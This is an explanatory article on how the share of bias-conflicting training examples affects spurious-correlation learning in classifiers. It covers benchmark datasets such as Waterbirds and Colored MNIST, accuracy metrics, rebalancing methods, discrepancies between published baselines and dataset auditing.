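# How the share of bias-conflicting training examples affects the learning of spurious correlations

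## What are bias-conflicting examples?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the correct answer in a model's training data but not in general. Bias-conflicting examples are the training examples in which the pattern fails. They are the only training examples on which relying on the pattern reduces accuracy, and there are usually few of them.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, an image-classification task that has become the standard illustration. The model must label the bird in a picture as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird. The researchers cut each bird out of its original photograph and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on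 water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

### Features, examples and groups

The core feature here is the bird, especially its shape. A core feature is a property of the input that determines the correct label wherever the model is used. The background is the spurious feature, also called the bias attribute. It correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it.

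The usual terms for individual examples, bias-aligned and bias-conflicting, come from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). An example is bias-aligned if a rule that uses only the spurious feature classifies it correctly, and bias-conflicting if that rule classifies it wrongly. For instance, a gull over the ocean is bias-aligned, while a gull in a bamboo forest is bias-conflicting, even though nothing is wrong with the picture or its label.

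A group consists of all the examples with the same label and the same value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has four groups, with these training counts:

- 3,498 landbirds on land
- 1,057 waterbirds on water
- 184 landbirds on water
- 56 waterbirds on land

The last two are the minority groups. Together they hold 240 of the 4,795 training images, so the bias-conflicting share is 5%. A model that used only the background would score 95% on the training set and 50% on the evenly split test set. The two minority groups differ in size because each makes up about 5% of its class, and landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1.

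Some papers attach these figures to the wrong groups. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) all list 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water. In the original paper, Sagawa and colleagues identify waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) and *ExMap* (2024) report the same. The swap doesn't change the total of 240 bias-conflicting images, but it makes waterbirds the larger class and landbirds on water the smallest group.

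### Standard training and memorisation

Standard training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how wrong the model is on input xᵢ with label yᵢ. The formula weights every image equally, regardless of group, so at the start of training the 240 bias-conflicting images make up 5% of the training objective.

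An overparameterised model is large enough to fit every training example. It can use the background to classify the 4,555 bias-aligned images and memorise each of the other 240 by details that do not recur in new images. Its training accuracy is then perfect and does not reveal its reliance on the background. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, until it classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, but it was right on only 60% of new images from its worst group.

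### What makes a feature spurious?

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no single formal definition of a shortcut feature. The proposed definitions cover different cases. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part must carry information about the label that the core part lacks, but in deployment it must carry no such information. Taken literally, this definition excludes Waterbirds, because the bird alone determines the label and the background adds no information even in training.

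A definition in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) fits the benchmarks better. Each example has a class label y, which generates the core features, and a bias label b, which generates the spurious ones. The two labels depend on each other in the training data and are independent in the test data. The bias-conflicting share is then simply the probability that they disagree:

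bias-conflicting share = 1 − P(y = b)

Under either definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on where the model will be used. If it will only be used on photos of ducks on ponds and sparrows in woods, the background is a good cue for telling them apart.

### The other benchmark datasets

Three other datasets with fixed groups, one of faces and two of text, appear often in the literature. These are the training counts that LaBonte and colleagues list for them, with Waterbirds for comparison.

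| Dataset | Label | Group sizes by spurious feature | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | 3,498 on land | 184 on water |
| | waterbird | 56 on land | 1,057 on water |
| CelebA | not blond | 71,629 women | 66,874 men |
| | blond | 22,880 women | 1,387 men |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | 57,498 without negation | 11,158 with negation |
| | entailment | 67,376 without negation | 1,521 with negation |
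| | neither | 66,630 without negation | 1,992 with negation |
| CivilComments | not toxic | 148,186 without identity term | 90,337 with identity term |
| | toxic | 12,731 without identity term | 17,784 with identity term |

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to tell whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Men make up 6% of the blond class and 48% of the other class, so the imbalance lies almost entirely within the blond class. This makes the term "bias-conflicting" awkward to apply. A rule that labels all women blond and all men not blond would misclassify 71,629 women as well as the blond men, or 45% of the training set. The most accurate rule based on gender alone would label nobody blond, since only 24% of the women are. In practice, the group that matters is the blond men, who make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training faces (0.9%).

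MultiNLI contains 206,175 training pairs of sentences. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence, and 76% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions. The other 3,513 pairs with a negation word are 1.7% of the data. The pattern is also of limited use because 84% of the contradictions contain none of the four words.

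CivilComments consists of online comments, which the model must classify as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious feature is a mention of a group identity, such as a gender, race or religion. The version in the table merges eight identity categories into one yes-or-no feature. The bias-conflicting examples are toxic comments that don't mention an identity and non-toxic comments that do. Their share is 38%, so the correlation is weak.

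The experimenter chooses the share of bias-conflicting examples in two synthetic image datasets, Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. For Colored MNIST, Nam and colleagues paired each of the ten digits with a colour and tinted 60,000 images of handwritten digits. A bias-aligned digit has its paired colour, with slight random variation, and a bias-conflicting digit has one of the other nine. Corrupted CIFAR-10 pairs ten kinds of object with ten image distortions, such as fog, frost or pixelation, in 50,000 small photographs. Nam and colleagues tested bias-conflicting shares of 5%, 2%, 1% and 0.5% in both datasets.

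A dataset can also contain more than one spurious feature. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) uses UrbanCars, in which both the background and an object placed in the scene correlate with the type of car. One picture can be bias-aligned for the background and bias-conflicting for the object.

### Why equal percentages are not equal bias

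A 5% share of bias-conflicting examples means a stronger bias in Colored MNIST than in Waterbirds, because the share at which the correlation disappears depends on how many values the spurious feature can take.

With two backgrounds, there is no correlation when half of each kind of bird appears on each. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) builds this into its model of biased sampling, where a ratio of 0.5 means that the spurious feature has no correlation with the label. With ten colours, half is not enough. Let k be the number of values and c the bias-conflicting share. In the construction that Nam and colleagues use, a digit has its paired colour with probability 1 − c, and the remaining probability spreads evenly over the other colours, giving each c/(k − 1). The colour tells nothing about the digit only when all the colours are equally likely:

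1 − c = c/(k − 1), and therefore c = 1 − 1/k

If the spurious attribute is unrelated to the label and its values are equally common, 50% of examples are bias-conflicting when the attribute has two values, and 90% when it has ten. Colored MNIST has ten colours, so at a 50% share each digit's paired colour is still nine times as common as any other. At a 5% share, it is 171 times as common. Waterbirds has only two backgrounds, so at a 5% share the usual background is 19 times as common as the unusual one.

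Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, shows a similar pattern. If the classes are equal in size and 5% of examples are bias-conflicting, knowing a two-valued spurious feature removes 71% of the uncertainty about the label, and knowing a ten-valued one removes 87%. It is therefore safest to compare shares within one dataset. Datasets with the same name can also differ. *ExMap* uses a Colored MNIST with only two classes (digits 0–4 and 5–9) and two colours, in which 485 of 50,000 training images are bias-conflicting.

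Papers also differ in which share they report. Nam and colleagues report the proportion of bias-aligned examples, so their 99.5% corresponds to a bias-conflicting share of 0.5%. Mertia and colleagues use "bias-ratio" for the bias-conflicting share, so a lower bias-ratio means a more biased dataset.

### Share, number and weight

Adding bias-conflicting examples can mean increasing their share, their number, or their weight. The share is the fraction of the training set that is bias-conflicting, and the number is how many distinct bias-conflicting examples the set contains. The weight is how much these examples count in the training objective, which a researcher can change without changing the data.

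A dataset with a smaller share of bias-conflicting examples can still contain more of them. Colored MNIST at a 0.5% share contains 300 bias-conflicting images, more than Waterbirds contains at 5%. Reweighting multiplies the loss on rare groups, which increases their weight in training but not their number of examples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, divide the loss on each example by its group's fraction of the training set, so that every group contributes equally. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. But there are still only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, and reweighting adds no information beyond what they contain. Oversampling, which draws the rare examples more often, has the same objective on average and the same limitation.

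Subsampling instead discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. This sharply raises the share of bias-conflicting examples but reduces their number. In Waterbirds, for example, the 184 landbirds on water must be cut to 56.

| Change to the training set | Images | Bias-conflicting number | Bias-conflicting share | Part of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,795 | 240 | 5% | 5% |
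| Discard half at random | about 2,400 | about 120 | 5% | 5% |
| Add 240 new bias-conflicting images | 5,035 | 480 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Reweight the groups equally | 4,795 | 240 | 5% | 50% |
| Subsample every group to 56 | 224 | 112 | 50% | 50% |

Many experiments change both the share and the number of bias-conflicting examples at once. When Nam and colleagues lower the share in Colored MNIST from 5% to 0.5%, the dataset stays at 60,000 images, so the number of bias-conflicting images falls from 3,000 to 300. With this design, the resulting loss of accuracy could come from either change.

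The names of the remedies vary too. LaBonte and colleagues note that what they call subsetting is called subsampling in one paper and downsampling in another. Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" to mean drawing examples with altered probabilities, while others use it to mean multiplying the loss.

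## How is reliance on a spurious feature measured?

Researchers usually measure reliance by breaking the correlation and seeing how far accuracy falls. They build versions of a training set with different shares of bias-conflicting examples, train the same kind of network on each, and test every network on images in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) did this for nine training methods on four image datasets, with shares from 0.5% to 20% and five runs of each experiment.

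Lee and colleagues test on unbiased data, where every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common. A harsher test reverses the correlation. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, add an artificial mark, such as a watermark in a fixed position, to medical images with two possible labels. They start with a mark that agrees with the label in every training image, then flip it in a randomly chosen fraction of them, which is the bias-conflicting share. In the reversed test set, the mark always indicates the wrong label. A classifier that used only the mark would score 50% on an unbiased test and 0% on the reversed one, so falls in accuracy on the two tests are not comparable.

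### What stays fixed when the share changes

If a training set has A bias-aligned and C bias-conflicting examples, the bias-conflicting share is C/(A + C). For a training set of 10,000 images with a share of 5%, the table shows three ways to raise the share to 20% and one way to add bias-conflicting images without changing the share.

| What stays fixed | Bias-aligned | Bias-conflicting | Total | Share |
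|---|---|---|---|---|
| (starting point) | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 | 5% |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| Bias-aligned number | 9,500 | 2,375 | 11,875 | 20% |
| Bias-conflicting number | 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 | 20% |
| Share | 38,000 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 5% |

If the total number of training images is fixed, each added bias-conflicting image replaces a bias-aligned one, which also contained a bird to learn from. If the number of bias-aligned images is fixed instead, none are lost, but the training set grows, and accuracy may improve just because there is more data. The difference is small when bias-conflicting examples are rare. At a fixed total, raising their share from 0.5% to 5% removes only 4.5% of the bias-aligned images, while raising it to 50% removes about half.

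Neither design separates the effect of share from that of number, because both add bias-conflicting images as the share rises. If a researcher instead discards bias-aligned images and the network relies less on the background, either the higher share or the smaller training set must be responsible. Enlarging the whole dataset at a constant share tests the effect of number, but it also changes the total. Separating the effects of share, number and total takes a grid of experiments that varies A and C independently.

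### Four kinds of accuracy

Let acc(g) be the fraction of test examples in group g that the model classifies correctly, p(g) the group's fraction of the training set, and G the number of groups. The main measures are:

- Average accuracy = Σ p(g) · acc(g), for test data with the same mix of groups as the training data
- Unbiased accuracy = (1/G) Σ acc(g)
- Bias-conflicting accuracy = the mean of acc(g) over the bias-conflicting groups
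- Worst-group accuracy = the minimum of acc(g) over all groups

Average accuracy hides reliance on the spurious feature because bias-conflicting examples make up so little of the average. When they are 5% of the examples, a one-point gain in accuracy on bias-aligned examples offsets a 19-point loss on bias-conflicting ones. At 0.5%, the same gain more than offsets getting every bias-conflicting example wrong. *Let Samples Speak* lists 89.8% average accuracy and 31.2% worst-group accuracy for standard training on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays.

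Unbiased accuracy is harder to read than it looks, because its floor depends on the dataset. With k classes and k values of the spurious feature, only one combination in k is bias-aligned:

unbiased accuracy = (1/k) · bias-aligned accuracy + (1 − 1/k) · bias-conflicting accuracy

A network that used only the spurious feature would score 50% on Waterbirds and 10% on Colored MNIST. A network can therefore get a respectable score on a two-class task while relying almost entirely on the spurious feature. One dataset Lee and colleagues use is BFFHQ, a set of faces to be sorted by age, with gender as the spurious feature. When 0.5% of the training examples are bias-conflicting, standard training reaches 73.5% unbiased accuracy, the average of 98.1% on bias-aligned faces and 48.8% on bias-conflicting ones.

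The measures can also rank models differently, as in this invented example with three bird classifiers, equally common landbirds and waterbirds, and a bias-conflicting share of 5%.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99% | 96% | 80% |
| Landbirds on water | 70% | 94% | 78% |
| Waterbirds on land | 50% | 58% | 78% |
| Waterbirds on water | 99% | 96% | 80% |
| **Average accuracy** | **97.1%** | 95.0% | 79.9% |
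| **Unbiased accuracy** | 79.5% | **86.0%** | 79.0% |
| **Bias-conflicting accuracy** | 60.0% | 76.0% | **78.0%** |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | 50.0% | 58.0% | **78.0%** |

Model A has the best average accuracy, model B the best unbiased accuracy, and model C the best accuracy on the bias-conflicting images and on the worst group. Model C's accuracy falls by only two points when the background is misleading, compared with 39 points for model A, so model C hardly uses the background. But it is also rather bad at recognising birds. The gap between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting accuracy is the most direct of these measures of reliance, but it has to be read alongside the accuracies, because a model that guesses at random has no gap.

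Worst-group accuracy is also noisy. In a validation set of 1,000 images with the same 5% share, each bias-conflicting group would have about 25 images. An accuracy of 60% on 25 images has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

Some language-model studies use a linguistic bias score, which shows whether a model's answers follow a grammatical rule or a superficial one when the two conflict. All these measures are based only on a model's answers, so finding out what the network represents internally requires separate tests.

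### Why published baselines disagree

Results for standard training differ from paper to paper, even though it has no correction for bias. The table compares worst-group accuracy in *Let Samples Speak* with the results of Idrissi and colleagues. It also includes Just Train Twice (JTT), a method that trains one model briefly and then trains another on data in which the examples the first model misclassified are repeated many times.

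| Dataset | Source | Standard training | JTT | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | *Let Samples Speak* | 72.6% | 86.7% | +14.1 |
| | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 85.6% | +0.1 |
| CelebA | *Let Samples Speak* | 47.2% | 81.1% | +33.9 |
| | Idrissi and colleagues | 79.7% | 75.6% | −4.1 |
| MultiNLI | *Let Samples Speak* | 68.1% | 72.6% | +4.5 |
| | Idrissi and colleagues | 67.6% | 67.5% | −0.1 |

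On CelebA, JTT appears to be a very large improvement in one comparison and slightly harmful in the other, though the second result is within the noise because JTT's accuracy varied by 7.7 points between runs. The two comparisons disagree mostly because their baseline scores differ. JTT's own score differs by less than six points between them.

Both papers use a ResNet-50 for the images, so the network does not explain the difference. But they choose the model to report differently. *Let Samples Speak* reports the last checkpoint, which is the network at the end of training, and lists standard training as using no group labels. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and batch size, with five runs of each. They picked the combination and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. For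 CelebA, this meant strong weight decay and stopping after about 40 of 60 passes through the data.

So the 79.7% depends partly on group labels, which were used to choose the model though not to train it. The 47.2% is closer to what a developer who was unaware of the groups might get. Either figure can be a fair baseline if the competing method has the same information and a similar amount of tuning. *Let Samples Speak* lists JTT, too, as using no group labels, but Idrissi and colleagues say that all the methods they tested need them in the validation set. If JTT was tuned with such labels and the baseline was not, part of the 33.9-point gain comes from tuning.

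Idrissi and colleagues also measured how much these labels matter by choosing models for their average validation accuracy instead. The figures below are worst-group accuracies averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

| Method | Group labels in training? | Chosen with validation group labels | Drop without them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 73.5% | 15.6 | 57.9% |
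| JTT | no | 74.1% | 19.7 | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | no | 76.2% | 13.1 | 63.1% |
| Class subsampling | no | 69.6% | 24.4 | 45.2% |
| Group reweighting | yes | 78.4% | 17.2 | 61.2% |
| Group subsampling | yes | 78.8% | 10.4 | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | yes | 80.5% | 14.9 | 65.6% |

Without group labels for the validation data, every method loses at least 10 points, and JTT falls below standard training. With those labels, the best method that also uses group labels in training beats standard training by 7 points. Standard training loses more than twice that much without validation labels. This supports Idrissi and colleagues' conclusion that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

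Early stopping and strong weight decay also matter. When Idrissi and colleagues kept the validation labels but allowed neither, standard training lost 9.4 points and group subsampling lost only 1.5. This difference is relevant to choosing between balancing methods.

### A different criterion for choosing models

Lee and colleagues looked at how four earlier debiasing papers had tuned their methods. Three did not say, including Nam and colleagues in *Learning from Failure*. As a common criterion, Lee and colleagues propose the Align-Conflict score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on the two kinds of example. If a is bias-aligned accuracy and b is bias-conflicting accuracy:

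Align-Conflict score = 2ab / (a + b)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies and is zero if either is zero, so a model can't score well by succeeding only on bias-aligned examples.

Averaged over the nine methods, choosing models by this score instead of by average accuracy raised bias-conflicting accuracy on Waterbirds from 42.8% to 61.1% at a 5% share, but only from 65.1% to 69.9% at a 20% share. On BFFHQ at a 0.5% share, it made almost no difference (51.1% and 51.3%).

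Computing the score requires labeling each validation example as bias-conflicting or not, but the training set needs no such labels. Lee and colleagues present the score as a way to avoid building a balanced validation set, which would take scarce bias-conflicting examples away from training. But unbiased and worst-group accuracy can also be computed on an unbalanced validation set with group labels. The score can also miss a failure in a single group, because it pools all the bias-conflicting examples. Model B has the highest score of the three invented classifiers above (84.8%, against 79.0% for model C), but it misclassifies 42% of waterbirds on land.

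### Benchmarks with stronger bias than real data

Most debiasing papers test bias-conflicting shares of 5% or less. Lee and colleagues added 20%, and the ranking of methods changed. On Colored MNIST at a 0.5% share, standard training reaches an unbiased accuracy of 34.6%, and *Learning from Failure* reaches 62.0%. At 20%, standard training reaches 92.8%, higher than any of the eight debiasing methods. On BFFHQ at 20%, standard training scores 95.5% and *Learning from Failure* scores 83.6%.

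This isn't because the bias has disappeared at 20%. On Waterbirds, standard training is still 19.5 points less accurate on bias-conflicting images than on bias-aligned ones. (These Waterbirds results come from a smaller network without pretraining, so they are not comparable with those of Idrissi and colleagues.)

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that the usual benchmarks differ from real data in more than the share. They describe a dataset's bias with two quantities. The magnitude of bias belongs to a single value of the spurious feature, such as "water background", and measures how far knowing that value shifts the distribution of labels. For a value s and labels y:

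magnitude(s) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / P(y | s)]

The sum is over the labels. The prevalence of bias is the fraction of examples whose spurious value has a magnitude above some threshold. The remaining examples are bias-neutral. Their spurious value gives little information about the label, so it makes little sense to call them aligned or conflicting.

With a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues find a prevalence of 1 in the usual constructed benchmarks. The prevalence is 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of internet photographs, and 0.15 for race and predicted risk of reoffending in COMPAS, a dataset from the American criminal justice system.

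Arithmetic partly explains the low prevalence. Suppose half of all photographs have a certain label, and 10% contain a cue that always indicates it. About 44% of the remaining photographs still have the label, so the absence of the cue is almost uninformative. Both values of a two-valued feature can be strongly predictive only if the feature is about as common as the label. Kuang and colleagues prove a version of this, and show that the two values are equally informative only if each label also makes up about half the data. Researchers can arrange that in a constructed dataset, but there is little reason to expect it elsewhere.

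Applying the definition to the standard datasets' training counts, with natural logarithms and the same threshold, gives a prevalence of 1 for Waterbirds, 0.42 for CelebA, 0.07 for MultiNLI and 0 for CivilComments. By this measure, MultiNLI is about as mildly biased as COCO. In CivilComments, neither value of the spurious feature passes the threshold, yet even the carefully tuned baseline gets only 61.3% on the worst group. Class imbalance may explain part of this low score, since only 11% of the comments are toxic, so worst-group accuracy may reflect more than reliance on the spurious feature.

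Kuang and colleagues built several versions of Colored MNIST to test whether the share of bias-conflicting examples matters. They compared the unbiased accuracy of standard training with that of *Learning from Failure*.

| Relation between colours and digits | Standard training | *Learning from Failure* |
|---|---|---|
| All ten colours indicate a digit, 98% of the time | 53.4% | 64.6% |
| One colour indicates a digit, 98% of the time | 89.8% | 63.3% |
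| All ten colours indicate a digit, 50% of the time | 91.7% | 69.7% |
| No relation | 94.1% | 70.2% |

*Learning from Failure* gains 11 points on the version that resembles the usual benchmark and loses more than 20 on each of the others. The pattern is the same on Corrupted CIFAR-10, but the differences are smaller. Kuang and colleagues describe the 50% version as having low prevalence, which is doubtful because all ten colours count as biased at a threshold of 0.1. The result for a single biased colour is better evidence for their argument. Together with the 20% results of Lee and colleagues, it shows that a method that gains on a severely biased benchmark may lose on mildly biased data, so a developer who doesn't know how biased the data is cannot tell in advance which to expect.

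### Auditing a real dataset

One approach is to examine the dataset before training. Drenkow and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed an auditing method that does this, called G-AUDIT. Their study was published in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2026 (ICT&health, *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, 2026).

G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute of the data two scores. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Detectability is how well a trained model can recover the attribute from the input. A spurious feature is a risk only if it has both utility and detectability, since a network can't exploit a pattern it can't detect. An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), used hundreds of trained models to check that this kind of screening finds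 artefacts that are nearly invisible to people.

In a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, which a model must classify as malignant or benign, the most suspicious attributes were not those of the patients:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
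| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Drenkow and colleagues suggest that image size and year stand in for the camera or the clinic. The original sizes remained detectable even after the researchers cropped and resized every image to the same dimensions. The utility scores are low, on a scale where 1 means the attribute determines the label and the background in Waterbirds would score about 0.7. The low scores agree with Kuang and colleagues' finding that real biases are weak.

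Even weak correlations can harm a model's performance. To estimate how much, Drenkow and colleagues used the artificial marks described at the start of this section. They gave a mark the same utility as the real attribute, trained a model, and compared its AUC on ordinary and reversed test sets. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one, and guessing gives 0.5. For the suspicious attributes in the skin data, AUC was about 0.2 lower on the reversed test set.

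That is an estimate of the worst case, because the artificial mark is perfectly visible and the test reverses the correlation completely, which a move to another hospital is unlikely to do. The audit does not show that any particular model uses image size, and it covers only recorded attributes. It also does not distinguish spurious features from legitimate ones. Age, for instance, is a real risk factor for skin cancer, so deciding which high-scoring attributes are a problem still takes medical knowledge.

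## How much does accuracy fall as bias-conflicting examples become rarer?

Under standard training, a network can lose more than half of its unbiased accuracy as the share of bias-conflicting examples falls from 5% to 0.5%. Nam and colleagues trained networks at four shares, using a network with three hidden layers of 100 units for Colored MNIST and a ResNet-20, a small image network, for Corrupted CIFAR-10. The accuracies are averages of three runs, and the image counts are bias-conflicting training images per class.

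| Share | Colored MNIST: images per class | Unbiased accuracy | Bias-conflicting accuracy | Corrupted CIFAR-10: images per class | Unbiased accuracy | Bias-conflicting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 77.6% | 75.2% | 250 | 45.2% | 39.4% |
| 2% | 120 | 62.3% | 58.1% | 100 | 30.2% | 22.7% |
| 1% | 60 | 50.3% | 44.8% | 50 | 22.7% | 14.2% |
| 0.5% | 30 | 35.3% | 28.2% | 25 | 17.9% | 10.5% |

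At the lowest share, the 30 bias-conflicting images per class are spread over nine unusual colours, so the training set contains about three images of each digit in each of those colours and 5,970 in the colour paired with that digit. A second version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, whose distortions are mostly noise and blur, gave unbiased accuracies within about four points of the first.

A network that used only the colour or the distortion would score 10%. When Nam and colleagues trained the same networks on unbiased data, they reached 96.4% on Colored MNIST and 80.0% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. With a 5% share of bias-conflicting examples, accuracy is already 19 points lower than that on the first dataset and 35 points lower on the second. At 0.5%, the Corrupted CIFAR-10 network scores only eight points more than the 10% it would get by using the distortion alone.

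### The shape of the curve

The same decrease in share lowers accuracy much more when the share is already low. On Colored MNIST, unbiased accuracy drops by about 5 points per percentage point of share between 5% and 2%, and by 30 points per percentage point between 1% and 0.5%. Across the whole range, each halving of the share lowers accuracy by 12 to 15 points.

The drop in accuracy per halving can't stay the same at very high or very low shares. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, a halving lowers accuracy by about 11 points at the top of the range but only 5 at the bottom, where accuracy is already close to the floor. At high shares, Lee and colleagues' 92.8% on Colored MNIST with a 20% share is 15 points above Nam and colleagues' result at 5%, a small gain for two doublings. The curve of accuracy against the logarithm of the share therefore looks like a stretched S, though it combines results from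 two datasets and two research groups.

*BiasEdit* (2026) reports that a similar small network trained with no bias-conflicting images classified only 0.6% of bias-conflicting digits correctly. Compared with the 28.2% in the table, this suggests that the first 30 bias-conflicting images per class make a very large difference.

Networks trained without bias-conflicting examples fail less completely on photographs. A ResNet-18 without pretraining correctly classified 38.0% of the bias-conflicting faces in BFFHQ and 21.7% of the bias-conflicting birds in Waterbirds. Both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, so the networks relied on gender and background. But they probably also used something else about the face or the bird, since otherwise they would have scored close to zero.

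A low share does not always reduce accuracy. Nam and colleagues also swapped the two features, so that the network had to identify the colour and the digit was the spurious feature. At a 1% share it reached 99.97% accuracy, practically the same as with unbiased data. A network trained to identify the distortion in an image instead of the object reached 98.3%. Accuracy falls steeply when the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature, for reasons the next section examines.

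Accuracy also depends on the strength of the distortion. When 1% of training examples were bias-conflicting, unbiased accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 was 35.4% with the mildest distortions and 22.7% with the most severe. This comparison mixes two effects, because a severe distortion is easier to detect and also makes the object harder to recognise.

### Does the share matter, or the number?

Nam and colleagues' sweep cannot answer this, because with a fixed total the share and the number fall together. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, varied both the size of each group and the size of the whole training set. They used five datasets and fitted this formula to the error on each group g:

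error on g ≈ σ² · n_g^(−p) + τ² · n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total. The first term is the error that only examples from the group reduce, the second is the error that examples from any group reduce, and δ is the error that remains however much data there is. The other symbols are constants, estimated separately for each group.

The CIFAR-4 dataset contains photographs of birds, horses, cars and planes, which the model classifies by whether they move by air or by land. The groups are animals and vehicles. The estimate of τ is practically zero for both, so a group's error depends almost entirely on its own number of images. The exponent p is 0.47 for animals and 0.54 for vehicles, which means quadrupling a group's images roughly halves its error.

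The total number of training examples matters more in other datasets. When predicting ratings from book reviews, it affects the error more than the group's own number of examples does. For skin lesions, the error on patients aged 55 or over depends almost entirely on how many of them are in the training data, but younger patients also benefit from the rest of the data. The estimates are imprecise, and Rolf and colleagues warn against taking the individual values literally.

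The formula also may not apply directly to bias-conflicting examples. CIFAR-4 has the same balance of labels in both groups, so knowing that a picture shows an animal doesn't help predict its label, and neither group contradicts a shortcut, whatever its size. The formula implies that adding data from other groups can never do harm, which is doubtful when the added data strengthens a spurious correlation.

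*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) includes the correlation in its model, which treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to correct its errors. A rule based on the bird takes more bits to state than one based on the background, but it needs few or no corrections. As the dataset grows and the share of bias-conflicting examples stays constant, the background rule needs more corrections, until the bird rule gives the shorter total description. The study compares the dataset size at which the model predicts this switch with the size at which trained networks change the feature they mainly rely on.

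A simple case shows what this implies for share and number. Suppose that there are two equally common classes, that the core rule makes no errors, and that it takes D more bits to state than the spurious rule. Let c be the bias-conflicting share. The switch then comes at a dataset size of

N = D / h(c), where h(c) = −c · log₂ c − (1 − c) · log₂(1 − c)

The entropy h(c) is the average cost of correcting the spurious rule, in bits per example. If D is 1,000 bits:

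| Share | Training examples needed | Bias-conflicting examples among them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 3,500 | about 175 |
| 0.5% | about 22,000 | about 110 |

At the lower share, the dataset must be six times as large, but it must contain a similar, even somewhat smaller, number of bias-conflicting examples. For this idealised learner, the number of bias-conflicting examples matters much more than their share. Real networks, however, don't switch completely from one feature to the other, as the intermediate accuracies on Colored MNIST show, and they aren't guaranteed to find the shortest description.

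### Added data can create a correlation

Rolf and colleagues found a case where adding training data worsened performance. Of 16,965 training images of skin lesions, 7,401 came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. Leaving that study out raised the AUC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. When the study is included, any visual trace of where an image came from helps predict the label, so the network may have learned such traces. Leaving the study out also changed the proportion of malignant lesions, which is another possible explanation.

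In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four large collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnostic labels. For each comparison, they trained one network on images from one hospital and another on images from two, then tested both networks on images from both hospitals. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though it made the training data more like the test data. When they cut the combined dataset to the size of the original one, the share rose to 51%.

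A hospital can become a spurious feature when a dataset combines images from hospitals that differ in how common a disease is. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% of those in another. Within either collection, the hospital doesn't help predict who is ill. In the combined data it does, because an image from the first collection is about five times as likely to show pneumonia. The bias-conflicting examples are patients with pneumonia from the hospital where it is less common and patients without it from the hospital where it is more common.

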